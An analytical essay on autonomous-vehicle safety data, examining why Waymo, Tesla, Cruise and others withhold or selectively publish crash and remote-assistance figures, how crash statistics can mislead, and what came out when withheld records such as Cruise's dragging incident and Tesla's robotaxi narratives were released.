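If a company withholds something its peers publish, the reason has to be particular to that company. This is clearly true of Tesla's driver-assistance narratives, and it was true of its robotaxi narratives until May 2026. Waymo refused to say how often its cars need help, but the other six companies refused too, so its reason need not be particular to Waymo. Waymo did differ from them in having remote staff overseas, which came out when Markey questioned Peña at the Senate hearing. Under pressure, Waymo (2026) posted the size of its remote workforce and the delay on its connections at home and abroad within two weeks of the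 hearing.

The timing of secrecy can show whether a company is reacting to its results. Tesla redacted its robotaxi crash narratives from the start, before it could have known how the service would perform. That counts against the idea that it began hiding them after a run of bad crashes, although it may have expected some. If Tesla started redacting again after a serious crash, that would be much stronger evidence that it was reacting to its results. For Waymo, similar evidence would be a late mileage update, or a new category of excluded crashes, after a bad few months. Waymo also says that its cars need less help per mile than they used to, but it hasn't published the rate. If it does so only once the rate is very low, its current silence will look more like an attempt to hide a high one.

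Companies that release only flattering figures are harder to excuse, since neither habit nor weak records can explain the choice. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 to about 6%, but it didn't say how many sessions there were. Waymo similarly wrote in its letter that requests per mile had fallen but gave no rate for any year, while stating that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. However, Waymo does publish a list of crashes that outsiders can check, including the ones that make it look bad. Tesla published its robotaxi mileage while it was still redacting every robotaxi narrative, and didn't say clearly which miles it had counted.

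Finally, a trade-secret claim is weak if rivals couldn't use the hidden fact. Rivals would probably gain nothing from knowing whether a Tesla was inside its approved operating conditions when it crashed, and the judge in the Post's case was not persuaded that NHTSA could withhold that information. Tesla also didn't answer Markey's question about crashes in which remote help played a part. Motional answered that it had no such crashes, without revealing anything about its technology.

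Trade secrets are also a poor explanation for Waymo's silence about its remote-help rate, though this case is less clear. The rate would be valuable to rivals, who could use it to estimate how many staff a robotaxi service needs. But Waymo has already published how many agents it has on duty and how many cars they support, so the rate would add little to what rivals can work out about its costs. It would add much more to what the public knows about how often the cars need help.

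## How can crash figures mislead when nobody hides anything?

Two companies can obey the same rules, publish every crash they know about, and still have figures that make the safer one look worse. A crash count depends on how well the cars drive, but also on how hard an impact must be to count, who notices it, and which roads the cars use. Critics who find a company's silence suspicious usually compare the company with a published figure for human drivers or a rival, and that comparison can easily be off by a factor of two or more.

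### Why thorough records look bad

Suppose two companies each drive 10 million miles and have 100 crashes, 20 of them serious and 80 minor. Company A's cars detect every impact and report it automatically. Company B relies on complaints, so it learns of all the serious crashes but only a quarter of the minor ones. A reports 100 crashes and B reports 40, which makes A look 2.5 times as dangerous. If A halved its crashes, it would report 50 and still look worse than B.

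Companies that report to NHTSA differ in how much they can learn about their crashes, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026).

Human drivers are an extreme version of Company B. They generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even those crashes, some to protect their insurance premiums. Tesla cites an estimate by Blincoe and colleagues (2023), published by NHTSA, that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries are never reported to the police.

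Robotaxi companies risk heavy fines if they fail to report crashes, and until June 2025 they had to report almost any contact. Even under the current $1,000 damage threshold, a light knock can be reportable if it breaks an expensive sensor, while the same knock to an ordinary car might leave a scratch that nobody reports.

Figures for San Francisco show that crash rates can depend heavily on the source of the data. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover used data from the state's ride-hail regulator and put human Uber drivers at 15.5 crashes per million miles. Police records for the San Francisco area give a rate of about 2.4 for drivers in general. The two figures cover different years and streets, but it is hard to believe that Uber drivers were six times as dangerous as everyone else.

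### How IIHS made the counts comparable

The number of federal crash reports can overstate the number of crashes, because two companies sometimes had to report the same one. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study from July 2026 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), corrected for this. It began with 1,692 reports on crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents involving Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others.

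The researchers then discarded 239 of those incidents, or 24.5%. A human had been driving in 107 of them, 88 happened off public roads, in places such as parking garages, and 76 weren't really crashes (a parking gate's arm coming down on a car, for example). Some incidents fell into more than one of these groups. Two more had narratives too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

For each of these, the three researchers read the narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had had no costly sensors and no company name on its side. At least two researchers had to agree on an answer, and they discussed the cases where all three differed. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%.

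This step reversed the result for Waymo. Its driverless cars drove about 50 million miles and had 372 of the 736 crashes, a rate of 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same four areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a direct comparison would suggest that Waymo crashed about 80% more often. But the researchers thought a reasonable person would have reported only 64 of the 372. Counting only those, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate.

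| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

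The apparent exception in Austin rests on only two Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. One crash fewer would have put Waymo's crash rate 48% below that of human drivers there, and one more would have put it 55% above, so the Austin figure is almost no evidence either way.

The obvious weakness of the method is that three people had to judge what a reasonable person would do, often from a vague description. But for Waymo to be only as safe as human drivers, they would have had to wrongly dismiss more than 40% of the 308 crashes they considered too minor. They also counted every "maybe" against Waymo. If they had counted only the 25 definite cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88% below the human rate.

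Road types are harder to match. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways in those years, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures, but they couldn't match the remaining streets exactly. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. The human figures for San Francisco also include Oakland and other places where Waymo wasn't operating. Arizona's low damage threshold probably adds some minor crashes to the human total in Phoenix, which would make Waymo look safer by comparison in the city where it drove most.

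The gap was wider for crashes that injured someone. Waymo had 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the 1.49 for human drivers. Part of the reason is that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied ones. An empty car puts fewer people at risk, which is a real benefit but not a result of better driving. The injury figure also rests on only 14 crashes, and the reports on seven more don't say whether anyone was hurt. If someone was hurt in all seven, Waymo's rate would still be about 72% lower.

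The method also depends on readable crash narratives, so nobody outside NHTSA could have applied it to Tesla's robotaxi crashes while Tesla was redacting the narratives. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to forbid companies from redacting a whole narrative and to require every company to report its mileage.

### Waymo's own studies, and the case for doubt

IIHS removed the Waymo crashes that a human driver wouldn't have reported, while Waymo's researchers instead add an estimate of unreported crashes to the total for human drivers. Their estimate assumes that unreported human crashes resemble the minor ones robotaxi companies report, which may not be true.

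In a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes their follow-up at 56.7 million miles, in which they split crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

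Insurance claims can be used to check crash figures without relying on police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a Waymo study covering 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the gap.

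Waymo's advantage over human drivers grows with the severity of the crash. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts Waymo's rate at about half the human rate for police-reported crashes, a fifth for crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, and a tenth for crashes with a serious injury. Under-reporting would produce a pattern like this, because minor human crashes are the ones that go unreported. The airbag figure is probably the most useful, since people rarely hide such crashes and an airbag can go off in an empty car.

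The Argument was replying to *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). Zipper had interviewed several independent researchers who thought it was too early to judge. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objected that Waymo controls what it releases and has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, pointed out that a software update could change the cars' behavior overnight, so data from old miles may be weak evidence about the current version.

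Zipper also reported a calculation that seems to show Waymo doing worse than people, but it compares two different measures. Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one every 64 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there has been one death in 200,000 miles of driving, but each car has been in a fatal crash after 100,000. The Argument calculates that human-driven cars are involved in a fatal crash about every 56 million miles. Waymo's rate is slightly better than that, but two crashes are far too few to show which is safer.

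Waymo didn't cause either crash. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one in which a human driving at 98 mph hit a line of cars stopped at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo. Miller writes that this crash makes up a third of a statistical case, circulating in the New York press in July 2026, that Waymos are more dangerous than the city's ride-hail drivers.

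Zipper is right that it's too early to judge deaths. Waymo's own director of safety research told him that the company hadn't driven enough miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone, and Koopman thinks that will take about 2 billion miles. The safety of freeway driving and future software is also uncertain. But Zipper also concluded that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash. For Waymo on city streets, that claim was already doubtful in January 2026 and became very hard to defend in July, when IIHS used a different method and got a result similar to Waymo's. The IIHS researchers don't work for Waymo, but they had to rely on its mileage and its accounts of the crashes.

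### Are Tesla's robotaxis four times worse than humans?

*By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, February 2026) compared 14 reported crashes in Austin with an estimated 800,000 miles of driving, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's safety report, the average American driver has a "minor collision" every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis seemed to crash four times as often.

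The two figures count very different things. The 14 crashes come from the federal file, which includes low-speed bumps. One robotaxi backed into something at 1 mph, another did so at 2 mph, and a third was stationary when it and a bus collided.

Tesla estimates its figure of 229,000 miles from other crash data. It starts with a federal estimate of how many vehicles are in crashes serious enough to need a tow truck, then multiplies by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own cars when people drive them. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, gives "near-deploy events" as its example of low-severity collisions, meaning impacts that almost set off the airbags. By this method, the average driver has only about three minor collisions for every major one, so the figure leaves out most scrapes and parking bumps.

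Comparing all of Tesla's reportable contacts with only near-airbag impacts makes Tesla look worse than it is. Two smaller problems have the same effect. The 229,000-mile figure includes highway driving, where crashes are rarer, while the robotaxis mostly drove on city streets. AGI Friday points out that Tesla's mileage covers only paid trips, but the crash file also includes crashes on test drives and between fares.

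Two other problems make Tesla look better. The robotaxis had safety monitors on board, who may have prevented some crashes. The mileage also includes some trips with a driver behind the wheel, but the file doesn't include crashes on those trips.

The IIHS figures allow a rough correction for the main error. At the human rate for Austin, 800,000 miles would produce about 2.8 police-reported crashes. In the IIHS study, the average share of crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to police was 22% across companies. Applying that share to Tesla's 14 crashes gives about three, close to the human rate. Applying Cruise's share of 35% gives about five, nearly twice the human rate. The right share could be higher still, because Tesla's crashes all fall under the newer rule that filters out some minor ones.

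Tesla would be four times worse than human drivers on this measure only if a reasonable person would have reported 11 of its 14 crashes. That seems too many, since the robotaxi was moving at 8 mph or less in 11 of them. But a slow or stopped robotaxi can still be hit by a fast car, and two of those 11 crashes hurt someone. The robotaxis were probably not four times as dangerous as human drivers, but they may well have been somewhat worse, even with a monitor to help.

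Tesla's redactions made the misleading figure harder to correct. If most of the 14 crashes were trivial, Tesla was withholding the evidence that would have cleared the company.

The problem remains now that Tesla runs cars without monitors. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blog critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, or about one every 80,000 miles. This is also a count of reportable contacts, so it can't be compared directly with police reports. Motorhead also found five robotaxi crashes, some from before the monitors left, in which a remote operator was driving. Tesla reported its system as engaged in all five, so it is hard to tell even which crashes to attribute to the software.

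### Tesla's safety reports for FSD

Tesla's reports on FSD (Supervised) cover billions of miles driven by customers, and most of the known errors in these reports favor Tesla. In July 2025, its chief financial officer said that a car on FSD was ten times safer. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but had compared them with all American crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a much larger group.

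Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters, counting only crashes in which airbags deployed on both sides of the comparison. FSD's advantage shrank from ten times to about three. Benedetti warned that this didn't show FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws. For instance, Tesla was then including miles driven on Autopilot, its simpler system for highways, where crashes are rarer.

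In November 2025, Tesla changed its method by leaving out Autopilot, separating highways from other roads, and publishing its definitions. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another safety device that can't be reset, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*. It counts against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions than the national average, but still used the towing figures as its baseline. It says these are the federal figures closest in severity to its own major collisions. Reuters points out that the same federal data record whether an airbag went off.

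The February 2026 edition shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. *Tesla Reveals Supervised FSD Has Driven Over 8.2 Billion Miles* (Shaikh, 2026) gives the figure for FSD, and *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Drive Tesla Canada, 2026) gives the others.

| Group | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage over this group |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas on FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million | – |
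| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without those features | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| US average | 660,000 | 8.0 times |

Active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, work whether or not FSD is on. Someone deciding whether to switch FSD on in a new Tesla should therefore look at the 2.4 figure, which is much less impressive than the one Tesla advertises.

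Koopman made this one of the main objections in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a point-by-point review of the November edition. The average American car is more than 12 years old, so almost any new car will do better than average. On the highway, Tesla's figures gave FSD 8.9 million miles per major collision, compared with 1.5 million for the national average and 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. FSD therefore went about 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the national average, but only about 1.8 times as far as the manually driven Teslas.

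Koopman had several other objections:

- Tesla's five-second window is much shorter than the 30 seconds in NHTSA's order. A driver who takes over from FSD in a bad situation and crashes ten seconds later doesn't count.
- Tesla learns of crashes from signals sent by the car, and the worst ones can destroy the transmitter. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data.
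- Drivers tend to use FSD where driving is easy, and it may switch off when conditions are bad, for example in sun glare.
- Tesla gives no figures for deaths.

Most of these arguments are persuasive, but one of Koopman's is weaker. He suspects Tesla of classifying roads oddly, because its baseline has more collisions off the highway than on it, while NHTSA finds higher death rates on rural roads than on urban ones. But the two comparisons divide roads differently, and one measures collisions while the other measures deaths, so they needn't conflict. Koopman himself concluded only that the report can't settle the question, and that a fair comparison might or might not show that FSD is more dangerous.

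By October 2026, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to Motorhead, who thinks the underlying record is getting worse. In the first nine months of the year, reported crashes with airbag deployments rose 186% on city streets and 160% on highways. These are crash counts, which would rise as people drive more on FSD even if the crash rate stayed the same.

Even a fall in miles per collision wouldn't prove that FSD had become less safe, because city streets now make up 42% of its miles, up from 36% in the November 2025 edition. In that edition, FSD went 2.9 million miles between major collisions on city streets and other non-highway roads, and 8.9 million on highways. If both figures stayed the same, the change in roads alone would cut the overall distance between major collisions from 5.1 million miles to about 4.8 million.

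### Tesla's reply

Tesla didn't answer detailed questions from Reuters, but on its methodology page it concedes that differences in reporting rules and unreported crashes may raise or lower the national average. It argues, however, that the "most direct and statistically valid" comparison is between its own cars with FSD on and off, and that this comparison also favors FSD.

The submission to European regulators breaks that comparison down by road type. Compared with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, cars on FSD had 69% fewer major collisions per mile on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collector streets and 40% fewer on small local roads. This answers several of the objections, because the cars are similar, the same equipment records crashes on both sides, and a mix of easier roads can't explain the gap if it appears on each type of road.

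Tesla's comparison doesn't account for drivers choosing when to use FSD. Tesla admits that it couldn't control for weather, traffic, time of day or how complicated the driving was. Suppose that on one type of road, easy miles produce 1 crash per 10 million and hard miles produce 5, whether a person or FSD is driving. People driving manually cover equal numbers of each, so they have 3 crashes per 10 million miles. If 80% of FSD's miles are easy, it has 1.8, or 40% fewer, without being any safer. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the real split is anything like this.

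Early figures from Europe also favor FSD. EVWire (2026) reports Tesla's data for five countries from April to July 2026, with no collisions on FSD in 26 million highway miles. At the rate for manually driven Teslas there, FSD would have had about nine collisions, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Drivers' choices about when to use FSD still could. A human was also supervising FSD in all of these comparisons, so the results can't show how safe the software would be alone.

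### When the company chooses the definition

Tesla's figures are weaker evidence than their size suggests because a company that picks its own definitions can pick favorable ones. Suppose any single reasonable definition has a 5% chance of making a system look twice as safe as a human driver if it is no safer, and an 80% chance if it is much safer. If the definition is fixed in advance, a "twice as safe" result is then 16 times as likely from the safer system.

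If the company instead tries ten independent definitions and publishes the best result, the ordinary system has a 40% chance of looking twice as safe on at least one of them, and the safer system is almost certain to. The safer system is then only 2.5 times as likely to produce the same announcement. Real definitions overlap, so trying ten would usually weaken the evidence less than this, but an outsider can't tell how many the company tried.

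Extra miles reduce the part of the error that comes from chance, but a baseline that is wrong by a factor of three will still be wrong by a factor of three after 8 billion miles.

There is no proof that Tesla chose its definitions because of the results they gave. Dropping Autopilot in November 2025 made its figures less flattering, which counts in its favor. But the towing data, the old national fleet and the five-second window all make the figures more flattering, and Tesla had a better alternative to at least the towing data.

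Waymo chooses its definitions too, and Zipper complains that it combines deaths with serious injuries instead of reporting deaths separately. But Waymo reports several kinds of crash and lists the individual cases, so people who dislike its definitions can apply their own, as IIHS did. Nobody can do that with Tesla's FSD figures, because Tesla doesn't release the crash data behind them and redacts nearly all its narratives in the federal file.

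## What happened when withheld driving data came out?

Outsiders once obtained the data behind a favorable figure for Tesla's software. In January 2017, NHTSA announced that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Getting the data behind that figure took a lawsuit and nearly two years.

Cases like this are a rare chance to compare what people inferred from missing data with what the data showed. Three more have come up since, one involving Cruise and two involving Tesla.

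### A 40% fall in crashes

NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since a driver using it died in Florida in May 2016. Tesla gave the agency mileage readings for 43,781 cars and a record of which ones had crashed hard enough to set off an airbag, and whether they crashed before or after receiving Autosteer. NHTSA published the percentage change in the crash rate but not the crash counts or the mileage. News outlets reported the result as a vindication of Autopilot.

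Randy Whitfield, a statistician who runs the consultancy Quality Control Systems, asked for the data in February 2017. NHTSA refused, saying their release was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". Whitfield sued, and a judge said in September 2018 that the agency's argument hadn't persuaded her, according to FairWarning's *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits*. The government handed over the data that November, and Quality Control Systems published Whitfield's analysis as *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

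By NHTSA's count, the rate of airbag crashes fell 39% after Autosteer, from 1.33 per million miles (86 crashes in 64.8 million miles) to 0.81 (192 crashes in 235.9 million miles).

The problem was the mileage data, which for most cars didn't include the odometer reading when Autosteer was installed. Tesla had supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it, but often one or both were missing. Suppose a car's last reading before Autosteer was 5,000 miles and its next was 12,000. NHTSA would have counted the first 5,000 miles as "before" and everything past 12,000 as "after", and ignored the 7,000 in between. If a car had no reading from before Autosteer, NHTSA counted no miles for that period, even if the car had crashed during it.

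| What the data showed about installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| No readings, so NHTSA assumed Autosteer came with the car | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| A gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| No reading before installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
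| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

Eighteen of the "before" crashes came from cars with no "before" miles, so they raised the earlier crash rate without adding to the distance. Without those two groups of cars, the crash rate fell by about 6% instead of 39%.

Even that figure depends on the cars with a gap between readings. Their ignored miles total about 59 million, far more than the 22.7 million that NHTSA counted as driven before Autosteer was installed. The crash rate in this group rose by 61% after installation if all the ignored miles came before it, and fell by 77% if they all came after.

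Only the 5,714 cars with exact readings are free of this problem, and their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. Whitfield's critics objected that he was dismissing most of the data. Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit* reports his reply that he had dismissed nothing and had put the records for every car online for anyone to check.

The 59% is weak evidence that Autosteer was dangerous. It rests on only 96 crashes, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 4% to 140%, allowing only for chance. The data also leave out cars destroyed in crashes before they received Autosteer but include those destroyed afterward, which makes driving before Autosteer look safer than it was. Whitfield raised this problem himself and said he couldn't vouch for the accuracy of Tesla's data. He also cited a study of insurance records that found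 13% fewer collision claims for Teslas with Autopilot enabled but no significant effect on other kinds of claim.

So people who inferred from the secrecy that the 40% figure was unreliable were right. By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". When Whitfield's report came out, the agency said only that it was reviewing the report (Insurance Journal, 2019). But the data could not support the further conclusion that Autosteer caused crashes.

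NHTSA's refusal wasn't good evidence about Tesla's cars, because the agency often fought requests for records. FairWarning counted 12 lawsuits since 2007 seeking NHTSA records, and the agency had to produce records in all nine that had finished.

### The part of the crash that Cruise left out

Cruise's silence did hide a dangerous fault. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

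Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had known and what they had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors for its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

The first news stories blamed the robotaxi and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise had a video that proved those stories wrong, and it showed reporters a version that ended just before the robotaxi reached the woman. It also told reporters the robotaxi came to a complete stop immediately after hitting her. The staff who drafted that statement shortly after midnight didn't know it was false. By morning more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging, but Cruise didn't correct its account.

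That day, Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed its driverless cars. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to let officials ask about it. Connection problems probably kept officials in those three meetings from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. One employee wrote afterward that they were lucky the DMV hadn't asked why the car moved again. Later that day, city transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

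NHTSA had the full video within hours, but Cruise's first two written reports under the Standing General Order did not mention that the robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. The unredacted narrative truthfully said that the robotaxi had braked hard and hit the pedestrian, whom another car had knocked in front of it.

Forbes reported the dragging on October 6, after a local politician described it. The DMV, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Cruise included the dragging in its third report to NHTSA, a month after the crash.

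The complete record partly favored Cruise. Exponent, an engineering firm that analyzed the crash, concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. To avoid her, the robotaxi would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just after she fell into its lane, but it started 0.25 seconds before. Cruise had therefore publicized the part of the crash that its software handled about as well as a person might, while omitting an action that no attentive driver would take.

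Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA covers all 950 copies of its driverless software that had the same collision detection system, so the sentence missing from one crash narrative concealed a defect in the whole fleet. This is a good reason to care about individual narratives even when a company's overall crash rate looks fine.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 over the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). That November, Cruise agreed to pay another $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement to resolve a criminal charge (Claims Journal, 2024).

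Quinn Emanuel and the prosecutors described Cruise's motives differently. The law firm said the evidence it had seen did not establish that leaders or employees meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a fixation on correcting the early news stories. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco.

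Both accounts could be partly right, because some staff may have meant to show officials the video while others kept the dragging out of the written reports. The admission is the stronger evidence about those reports, although companies sometimes accept such wording to avoid a trial. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and its owner, GM, and didn't interview any regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover GM's.

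### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

In Benavides v. Tesla, which led to the $243 million verdict, a company again failed to produce the most important record of a crash. This time a judge examined why and attributed the failure to negligence.

George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

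The car immediately sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of data on what its cameras had detected and what its software was planning to do. It then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. When the plaintiffs asked for the data in 2023, Tesla searched its servers and told them the snapshot had never arrived. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered both the snapshot and proof that Tesla had received it.

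The plaintiffs inferred that Tesla had hidden the data on purpose. They asked the judge to rule against it without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida declined both requests in April 2025. Her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) found that Tesla had been negligent, but that there wasn't enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy them. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analyzing the snapshot.

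That finding leaves some room for suspicion. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

The snapshot helped both sides. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, which at 62 mph left 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before the car reached them. The plaintiffs said that other recovered data would show the car's radar picking up the SUV from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away. They argued that Autopilot had detected the obstacle, planned a path straight through it and failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer told jurors that the data were "amazingly helpful" to the company, saying they proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

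In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $42.6 million to compensate Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, and $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal). Tesla appealed after Bloom upheld the verdict. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) recorded a brief from business groups supporting Tesla. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million.

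If Bloom is right about the cause, the snapshot's absence was not evidence of what it contained, because a careless search can miss helpful data as easily as harmful data. The size of the verdict is also an unreliable measure of what the snapshot showed. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly, so jurors may have been punishing Tesla partly for how it handled the data. And a single crash, however well documented, can't show how often cars crash while using Autopilot.

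### Seventeen robotaxi crashes

The release of Tesla's robotaxi narratives in May 2026 allows a fairer test, because Reeves had already guessed Tesla's share of the blame for the nine crashes on file in February, using only the fields that Tesla hadn't redacted.

The table compares his guesses with Electrek's summaries of the narratives. Under its simple rule, Tesla gets all the blame if its car ran into something stationary, whoever was driving, and none if another vehicle, person or animal moved into its car.

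| Month (2025) | What Reeves could see | Reeves's guess | What the narrative describes | Tesla's fault under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Contact with an SUV at 2 mph while both turned right | 0.30 | An SUV rear-ended the robotaxi as it crept forward, yielding to traffic | 0 |
| July | Robotaxi hit a fixed object at 8 mph | 1.00 | A remote operator drove it up a curb and into a metal fence | 1 |
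| July | An SUV touched the stationary robotaxi | 0 | An SUV crept into the back of it at a red light | 0 |
| September | Robotaxi hit a fixed object at 6 mph in a parking lot | 1.00 | It turned into a parking lot entrance and hit a metal chain | 1 |
| September | Contact with a reversing car at 6 mph | 0.20 | A car backed into it while going the wrong way | 0 |
| September | A cyclist touched the stopped robotaxi | 0.10 | A pedicab clipped its mirror at a red light | 0 |
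| September | Robotaxi hit an animal at 27 mph | 0.30 | A dog ran into the intersection and then into the robotaxi | 0 |
| October | Contact with something unknown at 18 mph | 0.50 | Its mirror hit a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street | 1 |
| November | Something unknown touched the stopped robotaxi | 0.05 | A scooter rider steered into the back of it | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3.45** | | **3** |

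Reeves was very close. Someone who had treated every redaction as an admission of fault would have said nine. The total doesn't depend much on the rule for assigning fault. Blaming Tesla for half of the first crash, because its car was creeping, would raise it to 3.5. Leaving out the fence collision, because a person was driving, would lower it to 2.

The test was easier than it looks, though, because Reeves could see that two of the nine crashes involved fixed objects, and he reasoned that those had to be Tesla's fault. For the other seven, he guessed a total of 1.45, and the rule gives 1. His largest error was on the October crash, where the visible fields didn't show what the robotaxi had touched.

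For these nine crashes, most of the accounts Tesla had withheld cleared the company. That fits a blanket redaction policy better than the idea that Tesla redacted them because they were damning.

The eight later crashes look a little worse. In five of them, the robotaxi hit something stationary. It backed into an electrical pole, touched a curb while parking, clipped a parked tow truck with its mirror, and hit a curb with a tire that uneven pavement had just punctured. In the other, a remote operator drove it into a construction barricade. That is a higher share than in the earlier crashes (three of nine), but with so few crashes the difference could easily be chance.

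Under the same rule, Tesla was at fault in eight of the 17. In AGI Friday's *Teslapologetics* (2026), Reeves counted five or six, depending on how one judges the puncture. His figure is consistent with leaving out the two crashes under remote operators. It would then cover only the software's mistakes, while the count of eight also includes the operators' mistakes.

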